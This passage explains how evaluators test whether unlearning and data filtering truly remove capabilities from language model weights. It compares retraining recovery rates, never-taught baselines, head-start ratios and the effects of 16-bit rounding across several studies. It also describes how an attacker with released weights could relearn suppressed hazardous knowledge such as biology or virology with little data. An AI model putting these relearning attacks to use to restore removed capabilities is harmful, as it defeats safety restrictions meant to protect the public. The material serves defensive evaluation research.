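In a retraining test, an evaluator briefly trains the restricted model on the restricted task and then measures it again. Suppose a model that had stopped writing working Perl starts doing so again after training on eight examples. Eight examples are too few to teach Perl, so most of what the model needed must still have been in its weights. If the model instead improves only as fast as one that never saw Perl, it is probably learning Perl from scratch. An attacker with the weights could run the same training, so the result also indicates how much protection the restriction would give after the weights are released.

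One way to express the comparison is as a head start:

$$\text{Head start} = \frac{\text{training tokens that a never-taught model needs}}{\text{training tokens that the restricted model needs}}$$

Both models train until they match the unrestricted model's score. A head start near 1 suggests ordinary learning. A head start of 10 means the restricted model needed only a tenth of the text that the other model needed, which suggests that the restriction had mostly suppressed the capability rather than removed it.

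*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that tests of recovery speed often lack a reliable baseline. If a skill returns after 100 training steps, an evaluator can't tell from that number alone whether the model recovered the skill or learned it anew.

Proud and Fram copied weights instead of retraining, but their experiment shows that a recovery can be misleading without a never-taught model for comparison. They reset the part of a small model that represents the names of certain entities, and its recall of facts about them fell to 6%. Copying in the corresponding weights from another model raised recall to 82%. But copying such weights into a model whose training data had left those entities out also raised recall, from 3% to 60%. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore have come from the copied weights rather than from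 facts kept in the rest of the edited model.

### Examples with and without the answers

If an evaluator retrains a model on the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and then asks for the capital of Canada, a correct answer may come from the retraining. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows how much the choice of examples can matter. It edited a model's weights to suppress a memorized secret and counted the secret as recovered if the model gave it a probability above 90%. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps. Training on background text that never mentioned the secret left its probability below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

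A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could detect the secret perfectly in the edited model, so some trace of it remained that the background text did not bring out. The fast recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a model may need only a few steps to learn a short secret from nothing.

Deeb and Roger use a method that falls between these two kinds of retraining. They randomly split a group of facts that the developer tried to remove into two sets, $T$ and $V$, then retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The facts are unrelated enough that knowing those in $T$ should not help anyone guess those in $V$. But if unlearning suppressed the whole group in a similar way, undoing the suppression for $T$ should partly undo it for $V$.

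Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a question asks whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on $V$ after retraining on $T$ as an estimate.

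In one study, researchers used three unlearning methods, including RMU, to try to remove three sets of facts that Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining. They then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. To calculate the recovery rate, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so any benefit from practicing the question format should largely cancel out. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

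The recovery rate slightly overstates how much of the capability returned because it does not subtract guessing. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored about 70%. Guessing would score 25%, so the retrained model would still have regained 83% of the original model's margin above guessing.

As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, about six points above chance. Some of that gap probably comes from reporting the best result. The same control isn't possible for the real facts, because Llama had already learned them.

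When the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them by unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, which is close to guessing. A benchmark that teaches a model invented facts and then removes them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a possible reason why retraining on other facts can restore unlearned ones. It tested a model that had unlearned the names of invented authors. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer and left out only the name, the model completed it correctly about 90% of the time. The unlearning had mostly suppressed the opening. Retraining on answers about other authors could restore the opening without mentioning the missing name.

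A token accuracy test gives the model the words before the name, so a version that scored only the name could detect this kind of suppression without retraining.

Deeb and Roger's method does not suit skills such as programming, because an evaluator can't easily split programming into independent parts. Learning about loops from one program helps a model with every other program that uses loops. For skills, the comparison with a model that was never taught the skill matters much more.

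### How fast restricted models recover

Proud and Fram managed to remove Perl from five models without too much damage to other skills. After retraining on eight examples, all five regained at least half of the performance they had lost. A model that had fallen from solving 94% of the problems to 41%, for instance, would have returned to at least 67.5%.

There was no comparison with a model that did not know Perl. The edited models also knew Python and Bash and could still solve some Perl problems, so the examples did not have to teach them programming in general. But it is hard to believe that eight examples taught that much Perl, so suppression is by far the more likely explanation.

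Roland and colleagues did have never-taught models. In their experiments on children's stories, they retrained each restricted model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed category. These are the compute ratios before and after, where 1 is the unrestricted model's level:

| Method | Before | After | Share of the gap regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
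| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The filtered models had never seen the removed categories, so their 41% is what ordinary learning achieves with this budget. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have concluded from GRAM's 38% that deleting the module had left part of the capability behind. MaxEnt regained far more, though its share is only approximate because its ratios have margins of error of 0.05 to 0.06.

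The result was similar in larger models, with 800 million parameters, and on realistic subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Retraining used 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the unrestricted model's training data on that subject. This reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM withstood retraining about as well as filtering did.

Roland and colleagues also found that filtered models and GRAM resisted retraining better at larger sizes. Some of this trend comes from retraining every model on the same 512 passages. The larger models had originally trained on much more text, so the retraining was smaller relative to their original training.

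Shilov and colleagues instead kept training until each model matched the unrestricted model's loss. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, directs knowledge of biology into a designated part of the network and then sets that part to zero. They compared it with RMU and with two ways of filtering Wikipedia. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

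| Restriction | Steps to match the unrestricted model | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unrestricted model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology text. To match it, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking needed retraining on two thirds as much biology text, while the RMU model needed about a tenth as much. The strictly filtered model needed about 7 times as much as the RMU model.

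Selective Gradient Masking also made the model slightly worse at general text, which calls for caution because a weaker model may learn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when their general performance matched that of the Selective Gradient Masking model, and then retrained them. In the later stages of retraining, the Selective Gradient Masking model behaved like the model with weak filtering. The comparison used models of 254 million parameters and measured only loss, so it doesn't show how soon any of them could answer a biology question.

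Rathi and Radford ran the same kind of race with medical text. Their filters worked in three ways. Document filtering removed whole documents. Loss masking let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them, and token removal replaced them with a marker. At 1.8 billion parameters, RMU's head start depended greatly on which filtered model they compared it with:

| Comparison model | RMU's head start |
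|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Rathi and Radford found token removal to be 10 times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Their summary attributes this result to filtering in general, but it does not hold for the other two filters. An evaluator who had only the document-filtered model for comparison might have concluded that the RMU model was learning medicine at nearly the normal pace. Document filtering leaves medical fragments in other documents, so the model it produces has still seen some medical text.

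Before retraining, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, so it would have seemed the most thoroughly restricted if judged by loss alone. Its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. RMU's disadvantage also grew with model size.

### When accuracy near zero returns to 80%

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a model can lose nearly all its accuracy and still recover. They made Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub in 100 successive rounds. The accuracy they report is probably token accuracy, since abstracts and source files contain no questions to mark right or wrong. These are the results for one method, which trains the model on random labels, at two strengths:

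| Stage | Target text, milder | Other text, milder | Target text, stronger | Other text, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 65.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| After unlearning | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After retraining | 80.8% | 65.3% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

After unlearning, no one could have predicted from the token scores which model would recover. The stronger version permanently lost the target text, but only because it lost everything else too.

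The retraining used the target text, so the return to 80.8% could partly reflect new learning. The other text is better evidence because it was not in the retraining data, and a brief run on different text could hardly have taught the model to predict it from scratch. That ability must have survived in the weights while the accuracy was 0.4%. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the target text restored performance.

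Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell the two cases apart in advance. For another unlearning method, they measured how far the model's internal activity had moved from the original, averaged over its layers. The distance was about 133 in the version that never recovered, and about 12 and 10 in two versions that did. All three had already lost most of their accuracy. The 95% interval for the largest distance is wide, from 60 to 206, but it doesn't overlap with the others.

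Internal measurements do not always agree with retraining. *Compared to What?* (2026) built two kinds of reference model. One never learned the birth cities of a set of invented people, while the other learned them and then had them deliberately suppressed. The suppressed models passed every behavioral test for forgetting. In models unlearned with NPO, probes no longer found the cities in the internal activity, but the models relearned them quickly, which suggests the knowledge had not been removed.

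The model may have recovered quickly because its weights were still close to values that had once encoded the cities. A short training run could then reach those values again, even though the model no longer had the answer in usable form. Fast recovery shows that restoring the capability takes little training, which is what matters for a released model, but it is less direct evidence that the knowledge had stayed intact.

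The only signal that flagged every unlearned model in the study was the log-probability of the right answer relative to its log-probability in a never-taught model. This ordinary next-token measurement requires neither retraining nor access to the model's internal activity. The study used single-token answers and models with at most 596 million parameters, so the measurement might work less well for long answers or for skills. Still, the result suggests that some failures of token scores come from comparing them with a fixed threshold instead of a suitable reference model.

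### Testing the saved model

Training software often keeps each weight in 32 bits, while developers usually release models in a 16-bit format that stores only two or three significant digits. If a small change $\Delta w$ moves a weight $w$ away from zero, saving the model in this format rounds it back to $w$ whenever

$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 8}$$

This erases any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight. For a weight of 0.0123, the nearest values the format can store are about 0.00006 away, so a change of 0.00001 disappears, while a change of 0.0001 survives.

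A gentle restriction can consist largely of small changes that rounding can erase. Rounding may therefore partly explain why Proud and Fram's early Perl edits had 2.3 to 7.2 times less effect on token probabilities in the saved copies, although those copies also ran with 16-bit arithmetic. Proud and Fram also cite earlier work in which rounding to four bits restored unlearned information.

Rounding can erase a recovery in the same way. Proud and Fram retrained a model that lacked Perl on 8 to 512 examples and tested it on 75 problems in both formats. With eight examples and the smallest updates, the 16-bit version lost 82% of the regained performance (95% interval 51% to 107%, where a value above 100% means the retrained model did slightly worse than before retraining). An evaluator who checked only that version could have reported that the capability had barely returned. With larger updates,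 nearly all the recovery survived rounding, so rounding offers no real protection against an attacker.

Counting the weight changes that rounding erases cannot replace testing the model. In eight fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended weight changes, but the number of harmful requests the models answered, out of 200, changed by at most eight.

### What a failed recovery proves

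If retraining does not restore a capability, that result applies only to the training runs and amount of data tested, and other runs might still restore it. Roland and colleagues expect that, with substantially more data or computation, even models trained on filtered data would partly acquire the capabilities they never learned.

Whether a capability returns can depend on the training settings as well as the amount of retraining. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected with RepNoise, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After trying a wide range of settings, they retrained it to an accuracy as high as they got by retraining the original model. An evaluator who tried only a few settings could have wrongly concluded that the protection was durable.

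An evaluator who retrains a model on the wrong examples could wrongly conclude that it has lost a capability. Xu and colleagues report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting in which accuracy on the target text fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after retraining. They did not use the target text in that retraining, although retraining on it had restored models fastest in their other experiments.

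A failed recovery is also uninformative if the same retraining can't restore a capability that is known to be suppressed. Proud and Fram skipped the recovery attacks on one new editing method because their attacks had failed to recover even half of what RMU removed from a comparison model. Deeb and Roger built a better positive control, a model that hid the birthdays of some invented people while still giving those of others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, which showed that their method could uncover at least this kind of suppression.

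A model may also resist retraining because it has become worse at learning in general. In another experiment, Proud and Fram edited internal features related to Harry Potter and Ireland, and the edited models resisted retraining better than most comparable RMU models. To test whether these models could still learn, they taught them eight new invented facts. The edited models learned five and the original model learned six, so the edits had not destroyed the ability to learn. But several models with the same kind of edit on randomly chosen features also resisted retraining, even though those edits had removed less knowledge. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than from locating the knowledge.

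Even a well-controlled retraining test can miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger expect that if each fact were suppressed in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.
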